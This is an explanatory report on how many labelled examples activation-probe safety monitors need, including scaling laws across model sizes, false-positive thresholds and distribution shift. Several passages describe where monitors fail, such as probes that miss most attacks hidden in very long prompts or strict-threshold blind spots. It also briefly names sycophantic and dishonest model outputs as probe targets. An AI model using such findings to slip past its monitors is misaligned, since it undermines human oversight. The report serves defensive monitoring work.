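Many of the peaks for the multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, came from how the software splits the training data into batches. The last batch contains whatever examples are left over. With batches of 200, a training set of 1,601 examples leaves a final batch of one, which can disrupt training. On the curated datasets, standardising the features removed these peaks. A team that sees a peak at a single training-set size should check its batches before looking for other causes.

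Ill-behaved curves are also harder to fit. The shifted power law's error was more than ten times as large on them, and it grew with the size of the violation. Yan and colleagues measured this error at the anchors used for the fit, so it does not show how much worse a forecast would be. The Hill formula can follow a sudden drop, but none of the three formulas they tested can follow a peak or a dip.

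Mohr and colleagues concluded from the earlier database, LCDB 1.0, that the large majority of curves are well-behaved and do not peak. Yan and colleagues object that this analysis compared only neighbouring anchors, so it missed slow rises that add up over many anchors. It also treated anchors as evenly spaced when each was about 1.4 times the previous one, which distorted the check for diminishing gains. The anchors were also four times sparser, and 12% of the data were missing. When Yan and colleagues applied their own tests to the old curves, they found that 8.1% were ill-behaved. The two conclusions are close, since 86% well-behaved is still a large majority. For a team, the choice of algorithm matters more than the overall rate of ill-behaved curves.

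These rates may not carry over to probes. Tabular datasets usually have far fewer features than a language model has activations. Yan and colleagues also used default settings, and tuning the penalty at each anchor might remove many of the peaks. But they trained and tested on data from the same source, so their results leave out the dips that a change of source can cause. Some of the dips they found might recover beyond the last anchor.

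### What theory can and cannot promise

Theory offers some guarantees about where a learning curve ends up, but few about how long it takes to get there. Some learning methods are universally consistent, which means that their error approaches the lowest possible value on every problem as the data grow. However, a theorem from a 1996 book by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi shows that no method can guarantee how fast this happens. For any method and any rate, however slow, there is a problem on which the error keeps returning to that rate or above it.

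In Hutter's memorisation model, the learner has to see each variant once to recognise it. Suppose that 5% of cases come from a million equally common variants. After 100,000 examples, these variants still add 4.98 percentage points to the error, so the curve would appear to have a floor of about 5%. The true floor is zero, but even after 20 million examples the variants add 1.8 points.

Restricting the learner to a simpler family of rules allows stronger guarantees. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that, for any family of at least three rules, the best achievable error falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly, where n is the number of training examples. The rate is exponential for thresholds on whole numbers, 1/n for thresholds on real numbers, and arbitrarily slow for the family of all possible rules. Linear rules on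 real-valued features, such as those a linear probe uses, also have a rate of 1/n. Error can fall faster on particular problems, but no method can guarantee a faster rate on all of them.

A team can't get a data requirement from this result, for two reasons. The theorem assumes that some rule in the family makes practically no errors, so it does not cover noisy labels or concepts that a linear probe can read only partly. The guarantee also includes constants that depend on the unknown problem. If the bound is 10,000/n, for example, it doesn't rule out any error rate until the team has more than 10,000 examples. The team can't determine these constants with certainty from a partial curve, for the same reason that it can't detect a distant break from one.

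*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) proposes a wrapper for any classifier that ensures, with high probability, that performance never gets worse as data are added. Each time more data arrive, the wrapper trains a new model but keeps the old one unless the new one is significantly better on separate validation data. Simpler versions without the significance test also worked in experiments, but they have no such guarantee.

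In *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, Pestov (2022) constructed a universally consistent method whose expected error never rises as data is added, on any problem. This settled a question that Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi had raised in their book. In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) extended the result to any number of classes with a general procedure for making learners monotone.

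A team can copy the wrapper by keeping its current probe until a new one beats it on held-out cases. This protects the deployed probe but doesn't make the data requirement easier to forecast. In the 3,584-feature example, it would turn the peak into a plateau from about 1,600 to 4,800 examples, which the team could easily mistake for a floor.

### What a partial curve can reveal

If the error rises between two anchors, the team can use Yan and colleagues' paired test to check whether the rise is real. Five anchors give ten pairs, so the p-value should be below 0.005. A probe that fits its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones is memorising. With more data, it may improve suddenly or not at all. Separate curves for each test source can reveal a rise in error that an average would hide, such as one on real conversations while the error on synthetic ones keeps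 falling.

A peak beyond the last anchor may not show in the measured errors, but a team can look for it by training probes on fewer features. The peak depends on the ratio of examples to features, so removing features makes it appear with fewer examples. The team could train probes on a random 400 of the 3,584 features, with several anchors between 200 and 800 examples. A bump in the error near 400 examples would be a warning that the same training method may peak near 3,584 examples when it uses all the features. Viering and Loog describe a similar check, the feature curve, which keeps the number of examples fixed and varies the number of features.

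Rare cases are harder to anticipate. In the dipping example, there is an 82% chance that a team with ten harmless examples has seen none of the extreme values that later ruin its probe. A flat stretch is also ambiguous, since it may be a floor, a plateau or the low point before a peak.

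## How many labels does an activation probe need, and can that be predicted?

A safety team often can't tell from one model's partial curve where the error will level off, but it may also have curves from smaller models. Those curves can help if label requirements change predictably with model size. Wu and Wei tested this on 20 base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On each model they trained two kinds of probe for six safety tasks, using 32 to a million labels.

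The measured requirements range from 32 labels or fewer to more than a million. A probe for harmful requests on a model with 72 billion parameters needed 120 labels to reach a probe error of 0.10. A probe for false statements on a model with seven billion parameters did not reach that error with a million labels.

### Six datasets built for long learning curves

A learning curve shows how many labels a probe needs only if it starts near chance and continues until it flattens. Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets. Many of the curves started close to perfect, and others ended while the error was still falling because the dataset had no more labels. On 7 of the 14 datasets they examined most closely, a probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels. None of the 14 had enough examples to train a probe on more than 31,623.

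Individual words often predicted the labels. A simple classifier given only the words and two-word phrases in each text had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 datasets. A probe trained on such data may learn to detect those words instead of the concept.

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

| Task | What the probe must detect | What differs within a pair |
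|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false factual statement | One part of the fact, such as the military branch in which a person served |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a user's false claim | The user's claim |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks the policy clause shown with it | The clause |
| General harm | A harmful request | A few words, such as "twenty pound" or "stage money" in a question about printing notes |
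| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside text that pushes a model to comply | The request, inside one of 261 wrappers |
| Prompt injection | A harmful request inside an email, web page or other data | The request, inside one of 65 templates |

A million labels in these datasets represent fewer than a million independent examples. The sycophancy dataset, for instance, presents each of 71,708 pairs of statements in ten conversation formats. Error might fall faster for a team that collects a new fact for every label. Some labels are also doubtful. A check of the general-harm pairs flagged 5.26% of them, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept all the flagged pairs.

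### A law for the floor and a law for the labels

The simpler of the two probes is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The other scores every token using the activations from all layers, smooths those scores, and takes the highest as the text's score. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

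With enough labels, the error of each probe reached a floor that was lower in larger models. A power law describes this floor:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

Wu and Wei fitted the law floor = A·N^(−α) to probe errors at a million labels, so "floor" here means the error a probe reaches with about that many labels. N is the number of model parameters in billions, A is the floor at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the floor falls as models grow. For the all-layer probe on the truth task, the fit to the seven Qwen2.5 models gave A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. With these values, doubling the model size lowers the floor by 14%, and halving the floor takes a model about 25 times as large.

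A second formula describes how the error approaches the floor as the number of labels, D, grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N)

The error starts at 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. At B/√N labels, it has fallen halfway from 0.5 to its floor. A model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach that point. This is the Hill formula from earlier with the starting error fixed at chance and the steepness at 1, so B is the only new constant.

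On the truth task, B was 3,427. The formula's typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.030 across 70 measurements, and its largest was 0.115. The square root is based on the measurements, not on theory. When Wu and Wei let the exponent vary, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across tasks and families for the all-layer probe, so the formula can overstate how many labels a larger model saves.

The last-token probe approaches its floor more gradually, so its formula needs a steepness constant, g:

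E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B^g/(B^g + (D√N)^g)

A probe that learns quickly at first can still need more labels to get close to its floor. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, B was 304 and g was 0.61. With these constants, at seven billion parameters, the last-token probe would get halfway to its floor after 110 labels, compared with 1,240 for the all-layer probe. The last-token probe would cover 90% of the distance after about 4,000 labels, compared with 11,000, but would need about 206,000 to cover 99%, compared with 123,000.

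### How much the constants vary

The next table gives the constants for the all-layer probe. The last two columns apply them to a model with eight billion parameters.

| Task and model family | A | α | B | Floor at 8 billion | Labels to get halfway at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm, Qwen2.5 | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.023 | 40 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen2.5 | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 0.063 | 39 |
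| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 0.049 | 470 |
| Jailbreak, Qwen2.5 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.112 | 750 |
| Policy violation, Qwen2.5 | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 0.092 | 840 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| Truth, OLMo-3 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 2,848 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Truth, Ministral-3 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 1,449 | 0.086 | 510 |
| Truth, Gemma-4 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 1,252 | 0.072 | 440 |
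| Truth, Qwen3.5 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 404 | 0.057 | 140 |

The number of labels needed to get halfway varies about 30-fold between tasks in the same family, and almost ninefold between families on the same task. So a team can't expect constants from one task or family to give a useful label count for another.

To estimate the constants itself, the team needs several model sizes. Wu and Wei refitted the floor law to neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. With only two sizes, estimates of α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and a negative α would mean that larger models are worse. With four sizes spanning a factor of at least 9.5, the estimates stayed between 0.17 and 0.25.

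### The labels each task required

Wu and Wei also read the requirements directly from the measured curves. These are the numbers of labels the all-layer probe needed on each Qwen2.5 model. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

| Target error | Model size | General harm | Sycophancy | Prompt injection | Policy violation | Truth | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5B | 3,200 | 210,000 | 30,000 | – | – | – |
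| | 1.5B | 790 | 2,800 | 3,900 | 610,000 | 200,000 | – |
| | 3B | 350 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 17,000 | 8,500 | 23,000 |
| | 7B | 330 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 11,000 | 16,000 | 61,000 |
| | 14B | 170 | 1,000 | 680 | 8,300 | 3,700 | 12,000 |
| | 32B | 120 | 740 | 460 | 5,400 | 6,800 | 4,200 |
| | 72B | 36 | 440 | 79 | 2,800 | 790 | 1,400 |
| 0.10 | 0.5B | 560,000 | – | – | – | – | – |
| | 1.5B | 7,100 | 130,000 | 270,000 | – | – | – |
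| | 3B | 1,400 | 2,800 | 15,000 | 410,000 | – | – |
| | 7B | 920 | 3,000 | 8,200 | 220,000 | – | – |
| | 14B | 460 | 2,100 | 5,300 | 150,000 | 17,000 | 96,000 |
| | 32B | 350 | 1,100 | 2,400 | 110,000 | 9,900 | 29,000 |
| | 72B | 120 | 780 | 1,300 | 88,000 | 2,900 | 20,000 |

Larger models generally need fewer labels, but on the truth task the 7-billion-parameter model needed almost twice as many as the 3-billion-parameter model to reach 0.15. Stricter targets can require far more labels. For general harm on the 7-billion-parameter model, the requirement rises from 330 labels at 0.15 to 920 at 0.10 and 19,000 at 0.05. On three of the six tasks, no model reached 0.05.

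### From the law to a label count

Solving the all-layer formula for D gives the number of labels that a target error E* requires:

D* = (B/√N) × (0.5 − E*)/(E* − E(N))

For the truth task on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (N = 7.62, the exact parameter count in billions), the law gives a floor of 0.147 × 7.62^(−0.216) = 0.0948, with the halfway point to that floor at 3,427/√7.62 ≈ 1,240 labels. Reaching a target of 0.15 should then take 1,240 × 0.35/0.0552, or about 7,900 labels. The measured requirement was 16,000, so a team relying on the law would have collected about half the labels it needed.

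The law predicted the error fairly closely. At 16,000 labels it gives an error of 0.124, and the measured error was 0.15. This miss of 0.026 is slightly smaller than the law's typical miss on this task, 0.030. Much of the gap is because all seven models share one value of B. When this model is fitted alone, it gets halfway after 2,132 labels, which would raise the estimated number of labels to about 13,500.

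For a target error of 0.10, the law predicts that about 96,000 labels are enough, but the measured error was still above 0.10 with a million. The law predicts an error of 0.095 at a million labels, and no model on this task was more than 0.012 from its predicted floor, so the measured error was at most about 0.107. Because the target is so close to the floor, a prediction that is off by only about 0.01 can give a requirement of 96,000 labels when even a million aren't enough.

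The same calculation for all six tasks, with a target of 0.15, shows how far the label counts can be off:

| Task | 7B, from the law | 7B, measured | 14B, from the law | 14B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 110 | 330 | 77 | 170 |
| Sycophancy | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Prompt injection | 160 | 1,600 | 110 | 680 |
| Policy violation | 5,300 | 11,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 |
| Truth | 7,900 | 16,000 | 4,600 | 3,700 |
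| Jailbreak | 7,300 | 61,000 | 3,800 | 12,000 |

The data ratio ranges from 0.1 to 1.2, and the law underestimates the data needed in 9 of the 12 cases. Its constants come from fits that included the same curves, so these predictions are not true forecasts.

Fixing the steepness g at 1 explains part of the shortfall. On general harm and prompt injection, the all-layer probe's best-fitting g is about 0.4. Refitting g and B raises the estimates for the seven-billion-parameter model from 110 to about 210 on general harm and from 160 to about 770 on prompt injection. A team with enough anchors should therefore fit g, even though holding it at 1 barely affects the error forecast on most tasks.

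### Tests on models and label counts left out of the fit

Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to some measurements and predicted others. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.02 of the measured probe error.

| What the laws predicted | Predictions | Within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| The next larger model, at the most labels | 72 | 72% |
| The next larger model, at every label count | 702 | 47% |
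| The 32B and 72B models from 0.5B to 7B, all-layer probe | 120 | 46% |
| The 32B and 72B models from 0.5B to 7B, last-token probe | 94 | 40% |
| A million labels from up to 100,000, all-layer probe | 42 | 52% |
| A million labels from up to 100,000, last-token probe | 21 | 76% |

The 72% figure covers only the flat end of the curve. The middle, which matters more when deciding how many labels to collect, was harder to predict. Extending the all-layer probe's curves to ten times as many labels also succeeded only about half the time.

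A forecast across model sizes should at least beat persistence, the assumption that the next larger model will have the same error as the largest one measured. This baseline is demanding because neighbouring models differ little. The floor law's forecasts came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for persistence.

The law's advantage over persistence grew as predictions extended further beyond the fitted models. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to models with up to three billion parameters and predicted the errors of larger ones at the highest label count. For the model with seven billion parameters, the law and persistence were each within 0.02 of the actual error in 64% of cases. For the one with 72 billion, the law was that close in 73% of cases and persistence in 18%. Across whole curves for the two largest models, the figures were 39% for the law and 9% for persistence.

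Smaller models help because they provide evidence about the floor, which often can't be separated from the exponent using a single curve. Four models with six anchors each provide 24 measurements, and the two laws use them to fit only A, α and B. The trend across sizes also limits the plausible range for the next floor. This benefit depends on the laws having the right shape, and sharing one B across models causes its own errors, as the truth example shows.

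But borrowing from smaller models saves labels only if a fit to small datasets is good enough. The same labelled texts can train a probe on any model, so a team with a million labels for its small models already has them for the large one. In that case the floor law saves the computation needed to probe the large model, not labels.

The floors were more reliable for ruling out targets. Wu and Wei compared each Qwen2.5 model's predicted floor with targets of 0.15 and 0.10 on all six tasks. In 80 of 84 cases, the floor correctly indicated whether a million labels would be enough. Two of the four mistakes made an unreachable target look reachable with that many labels, and the other two would have led a team to give up on a reachable one. The floors came from fits to all seven models at a million labels, so a team with less data should expect more mistakes.

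### More labels or a larger model

If a team can choose which model its probe reads, using a larger model may be a cheaper way to reach the target than collecting more labels. *Grounding Probes* (2026), for example, describes hallucination detectors that read a separate "observer" model instead of the one that wrote the text.

Wu and Wei approximated the computation needed to run the training examples through a model by multiplying its parameters by the number of labels. Fitted to up to 10,000 labels per model, the laws predicted that reaching an error of 0.13 on the truth task would take 14,900 labels for the model with seven billion parameters and 7,230 for the next model, with 14 billion. By this measure, the larger model needs about 5% less computation, and the measured curves confirmed that it needs less. But the prediction for the smaller model was too low, since that model needed 16,000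 labels even to reach an error of 0.15.

They repeated the exercise with 1,000 to 31,623 labels already available. They kept the 45 cases in which both options reached the target and one cost at least twice as much as the other.

| Rule | Correct choices out of 45 |
|---|---|
| The two probe laws | 33 |
| Move to a larger model once the current curve has flattened | 26 |
| A joint formula from language-model scaling (Kaplan and colleagues) | 20 |
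| The current model's own curve, extended with a floor | 18 |
| An additive formula from language-model scaling (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 17 |

The gap between 33 and 18 overstates the value of borrowing from smaller models. The own-curve rule is to buy labels whenever the extended curve reaches the target, without comparing costs, so it can lead to the more expensive option even when the forecast is accurate. The cases also leave out targets that one of the options can't reach, where a wrong choice does the most harm.

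The cost measure also leaves out the price of a label. When experts must do the labeling and their labels are expensive, the model that needs fewer labels becomes more attractive. If the larger model runs only to support the probe, the team also has to pay to run it on every monitored conversation.

### The best probe design depends on the number of labels

On the truth task, the last-token probe did better than the all-layer probe with few labels but worse with many. With 32 labels on the largest Qwen2.5 model, its AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe first scored higher at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at 31,623 on the other four.

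Fitted to models with up to 14 billion parameters, the laws predicted one such crossing at 9,300 labels for the 32-billion-parameter model. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. In 200 random combinations of model and label count across the six tasks, choosing designs with the laws gave the better design, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time, compared with 68% for a fixed rule that switches designs at 10,000 labels.

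McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a similar pattern when they trained probes to recognise situations that could lead to serious harm. A probe that averages over all tokens did best on small training sets. Designs that weight some tokens more than others did best only above a minimum amount of data.

A small pilot can therefore favour the wrong design. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026), a study of models that generate human movement, a pilot with 52 training prompts and 12 test prompts favoured a readout with one feature over a probe with 512. The larger probe overtook it between 52 and 100 training prompts. The pilot's test set was also too small to settle the comparison. Kielhöfer's advice to choose the design with the better current score is thus risky when one design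 has many more weights than the other.

Probing a different layer can lower the error without any new labels. Wu and Wei found that the best layer for the last-token probe was 64% to 80% of the way through each Qwen2.5 model. With 100,000 labels, probing that layer instead of the last one lowered the error by 0.018 to 0.085. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference, even with a million labels.

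Regularisation can matter as much. One full-size probe in *Grounding Probes* reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on its 15,090 training examples, but such probes scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. Reducing the number of features before training helped, but a stronger regularisation penalty alone helped as much. A team that sees such a gap should tune the penalty before paying for more labels.

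Asking the language model about the task can also reduce the number of labels a probe needs. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the resulting activations. They recommend this method for its data efficiency, but the model has to process each passage again with the question attached.

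### Why some concepts need more examples

Many probes need far fewer labels than probes on the truth task. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.81 on six models with 90 labelled examples, and 0.894 to 0.957 with 900. The paper describes the gains as diminishing beyond half of the data, but going from 450 to 900 examples still removed 12% to 32% of the remaining probe error, so these curves had not levelled off.

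Checkervarty investigated why some concepts need more labels than others. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. For each learning curve, Checkervarty estimated the half-gain size, the number of examples needed to achieve half of the total improvement. The median was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction-following.

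The concepts differ in how well training on one kind of example prepares the probe for another. Each concept had four to six kinds of test conversation, such as medical notes or tool calls for the high-stakes concept. When a probe was trained only on the kind it was tested on, the median half-gain size was 7 to 11 synthetic examples for all three concepts. With mixed training data, the high-stakes probe needed about the same number, the harmful-reply probe about twice as many, and the instruction probe about five times as many. For example, training a probe to detect unjustified refusals does little to help it detect answers that contradict their source.

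A team can estimate this multiplier before it sees any real traffic. It lists the K kinds of conversation its concept covers, generates examples of each, trains a probe on one kind and tests it on the others. If the average AUROC on the other kinds is T, Checkervarty's rule is:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The multiplier is 1 when one kind fully covers the others (T = 1), and K when the kinds have nothing in common (T = 0.5).

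| Concept | Kinds (K) | AUROC on other kinds (T) | Multiplier from the rule | Measured multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.98 | 1.1 | About 1 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.86 | 1.8 | About 2 |
| Instruction followed | 6 | 0.80 | 3.0 | About 5 |

The rule was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 individual test collections with real examples, but for only 8 of 13 with generated ones. It is more useful for ranking concepts than for setting an exact budget. The half-gain sizes are also uncertain, since the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves.

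A small half-gain size also doesn't mean the probe will reach its target. Checkervarty's high-stakes probes trained on synthetic data from detailed prompts levelled off at AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, while probes trained on the test collections' own data reached 0.98. In one case, with instruction data that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from a general prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.78 at 80 examples and then fell to 0.71 at 590, much like the dips described earlier.

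Checkervarty's probes need tens or hundreds of labels, while Wu and Wei's often need thousands. These results are compatible because minimal pairs remove most of the easy cues that a probe can learn from a few examples. A team should expect to need thousands of labels if its monitor has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with nearly the same wording, and fewer if the two classes differ in obvious ways.

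### When harmful examples are scarce

A single label count suits balanced datasets, but a team may have thousands of harmless examples and only a handful of harmful ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with 1 to 10 positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty.

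The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit was close to zero. A team with very few harmful examples should therefore use all its harmless ones, which are usually easy to collect.

On spam, doubling the number of positives with examples generated by a language model improved performance about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using generated examples to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they started to learn the language model's writing style. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so a probe for a rare and subtle form of misbehaviour may need many more positives.

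### New models, new tasks and low false-positive rates

Deployed models have usually had further training to follow instructions, and this changes the constants. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes for the truth task on the instruction-tuned versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the probes' error for every combination of model size and label count, by 0.084 on average. An overestimate that large could lead a team to buy many times more labelled data than it needs.

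The form of the laws carried over to instruction-tuned models better than the fitted constants did. When refitted to the smaller instruction-tuned models, the laws predicted the next larger one to within 0.02 across whole curves in 24 of 32 cases, compared with 13 for persistence. A team can therefore use the same method on its deployed models if it measures the smaller versions after instruction tuning.

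A team that already has a probe for the base model may not need to start again. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on later versions of the same model. The laws describe probes trained from scratch, so they don't predict how many labels a team would need to update an existing probe.

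It is also unclear which size to enter into the floor law for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. One such Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses three billion per token. The law for its family gives an error of 0.028 at the full size and 0.089 at the smaller one, and the measured error was 0.044.

Wu and Wei also trained and tested each probe on data built the same way. The truth and sycophancy tests used types of fact that were absent from training, so a probe might be tested on places of burial without having trained on any, but the sentence templates and sources were similar. Real traffic will differ more from the training data, and the laws have no term for that difference.

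Most deployed monitors have a limit on false alarms, so Wu and Wei refitted the laws to the share of harmful cases a probe misses at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the starting point to 0.99 for a 1% false-positive rate and 0.999 for a 0.1% rate, because a probe that guesses at random would miss those shares. At 1%, the all-layer formula's predictions were typically off by 0.022 to 0.058 across four tasks, compared with 0.024 to 0.036 when predicting probe error. At 0.1%, they were typically off by 0.011 to 0.033.

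The same formulas can therefore describe a stricter measure of performance, with new constants. Wu and Wei tested only how well the formulas fit existing measurements, so the formulas' accuracy in forecasting performance for a larger model or dataset at these false-positive rates is still unknown.

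## What changes when the target is a deployed monitor?

Most of the probe curves so far track error on a balanced test set built in the same way as the training data. A deployed monitor has to catch rare attacks while raising very few false alarms, on traffic that differs from its training data. The traffic, the rules and the monitored model also change over time. A forecast from a clean learning curve doesn't account for any of this, so it tends to be too optimistic.

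### Very low false-positive rates

A monitor can have a good AUROC and still miss most attacks, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a deployed monitor uses only a very strict one. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

share of attacks caught = Φ(d − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is how many standard deviations the threshold is above the average score for harmless inputs. A false-positive rate of 1% requires a z of 2.33, and a rate of 0.1% requires 3.09.

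| AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

Real scores don't follow this model exactly, but they show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six collections of conversations from outside the training data. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

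Two monitors with similar overall scores can also catch very different shares of harmful cases at a strict threshold. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a small text classifier with a language model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, were within one point of each other on a 100-point scale. At a 1% false-positive rate, the small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. The reasoning model's scores for individual cases cluster near 0 and 1, so they barely distinguish among the most suspicious cases.

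A team should therefore plot its learning curve at the false-positive rate it plans to use, which takes a lot of harmless test data. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 10,000 harmless cases should produce about 10 false alarms. By chance, the count will vary between 5 and 18 about 96% of the time, so the same monitor could appear to have a rate of 0.05% or 0.18%. The standard error of such a count is roughly its square root, so getting it down to 10% of the count takes about 100 false alarms, or about 100,000 harmless cases.

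A team can need fewer cases to show that a monitor meets a limit on false alarms if the monitor's true false-alarm rate is well below that limit. If 3,000 harmless cases produce no alarms, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. But a monitor with a true rate of 0.05% would pass that test only 22% of the time. With 20,000 harmless cases, the team could accept any monitor that raises 12 alarms or fewer. A monitor with a true rate of 0.1% would then pass about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.05% would pass about 79% of the time.

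The same noise affects the learning curve through the threshold. If a team sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 10,000 harmless cases, the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.05% and 0.17%. In the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.95, the share of attacks caught is 17% at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one, a difference that could easily exceed the gain from one anchor to the next. Using the same harmless cases at every anchor cancels some of this noise.

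A team can also relax the target by using its probe as a first filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The full system flags only 0.05% of traffic. In the bell-curve model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 77% of attacks at a 5.5% false-positive rate but only 22% at 0.1%, so it may need far fewer labels as a filter than on its own.

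### Rare attacks and the cost of testing

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches half of all attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million conversations, it catches 5 of the 10 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 200 is real. This is why developers often care more about false alarms than about misses.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. With a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks, their selected design raised fewer false alarms on short coding prompts (0.21% instead of 0.7%) but missed more short attacks (16.71% instead of 8.58%). A data requirement calculated for one set of weights therefore doesn't apply to another.

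The data needed to test a monitor can far exceed the data needed to train it. These are the numbers of short prompts that Kramár and colleagues used at each stage:

| Stage | Harmless prompts from ordinary use | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,206 | 1,928 |
| Choosing the threshold | 8,283 | 483 |
| Final test | 33,132 | 918 |

Harmless test data is usually easy to get because nearly all real traffic is harmless. The share of traffic a monitor flags is therefore roughly an upper limit on its false-positive rate, and nobody has to label anything. Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% figure by running their system on a month of production traffic.

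Harmless cases that resemble attacks are harder to find. Kramár and colleagues report false-alarm rates for short security questions that are nearly all multiples of 1/149, so their selected probe's rate of 6.71% probably means 10 false alarms in 149 questions. A 95% interval for that rate is about 4% to 12%.

Measuring the share of attacks the monitor catches requires even more labels. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, a team would have to label about five million random conversations to find 50 attacks. If the monitor caught 45 of them, the 95% interval for the share caught would still run from about 78% to 97%.

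Teams therefore rely on attacks written for testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers, people who try to get past a system's safeguards so that its developers can fix them. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. A test of this size measures the miss rate precisely, but only for attacks like those the red-teamers wrote.

### When real traffic differs from the training data

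A learning curve measured on held-out synthetic data can keep falling after the error on real traffic has levelled off. Suppose a monitor trained on n synthetic examples misses a share 2/√n of new synthetic attacks, and 90% of real attacks resemble the synthetic ones. The other 10% are of a kind the generator never produces, and the monitor misses 60% of those however much synthetic data it gets.

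| Synthetic examples | Synthetic attacks missed | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 6.6% |

The real miss rate can't fall below 6%, and this limit can't be seen in the synthetic curve. Going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 lowers the real miss rate by only 1.2 points. If the missing kind is as easy to learn as the others, adding 500 examples of it to the original 10,000 would lower the rate to 2.7%.

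Kramár and colleagues tested a standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. After training on short prompts, it missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. A probe of the same type whose training included long prompts missed 1.34% of the long attacks and 9.40% of the short ones. A learning curve measured only on short attacks would have shown almost no sign of the failure on long prompts or of the improvement.

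Changing the monitor's design was an alternative to adding data. The selected design scores short windows of text and takes the highest score. It missed only 3.03% of long attacks, without the expense of training on long prompts.

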